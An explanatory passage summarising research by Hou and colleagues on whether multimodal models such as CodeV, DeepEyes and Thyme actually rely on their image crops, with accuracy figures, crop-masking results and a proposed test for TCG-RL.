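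For the evaluation, Hou and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-4o. They counted an example as faithful if the answer was correct and at least one crop showed an object the question asked about. On V*, a visual search benchmark, CodeV and DeepEyes were both 84.8% accurate, but CodeV met this standard on 68.0% of examples and DeepEyes on 49.7%. Thyme was 82.7% accurate and met it on only 7.0%, mostly because it rarely used its tools. Accuracy again did not show how the models used the image, and rewarding relevant crops did not make CodeV less accurate than DeepEyes.

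A relevant crop may still have no effect on the answer, so Hou and colleagues also masked the crops, replaced them with noise or a random part of the image, or removed them.

| Model | Reasoning changed | Final answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| CodeV | 79.2% to 90.1% | 8.0% to 9.6% |
| DeepEyes | 2.6% to 6.3% | 4.7% to 5.8% |

CodeV's reasoning depended heavily on the crops, an improvement over DeepEyes, but its final answer changed in fewer than one in ten cases. Hou and colleagues found that the model often reached the same answer in another way, such as by reasoning from text alone. A relevant crop, even one that shapes the reasoning, is therefore weak evidence that the answer depended on it. The crop may still have contributed to the original answer, since an answer can stay the same if the model has enough other evidence for it.

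Researchers could easily run the same test on TCG-RL by masking the crops, or editing a fact in the rationale, and checking whether the label changes. Comparing the results with those for ordinary GRPO would show whether rewarding true statements also makes the label depend on them.
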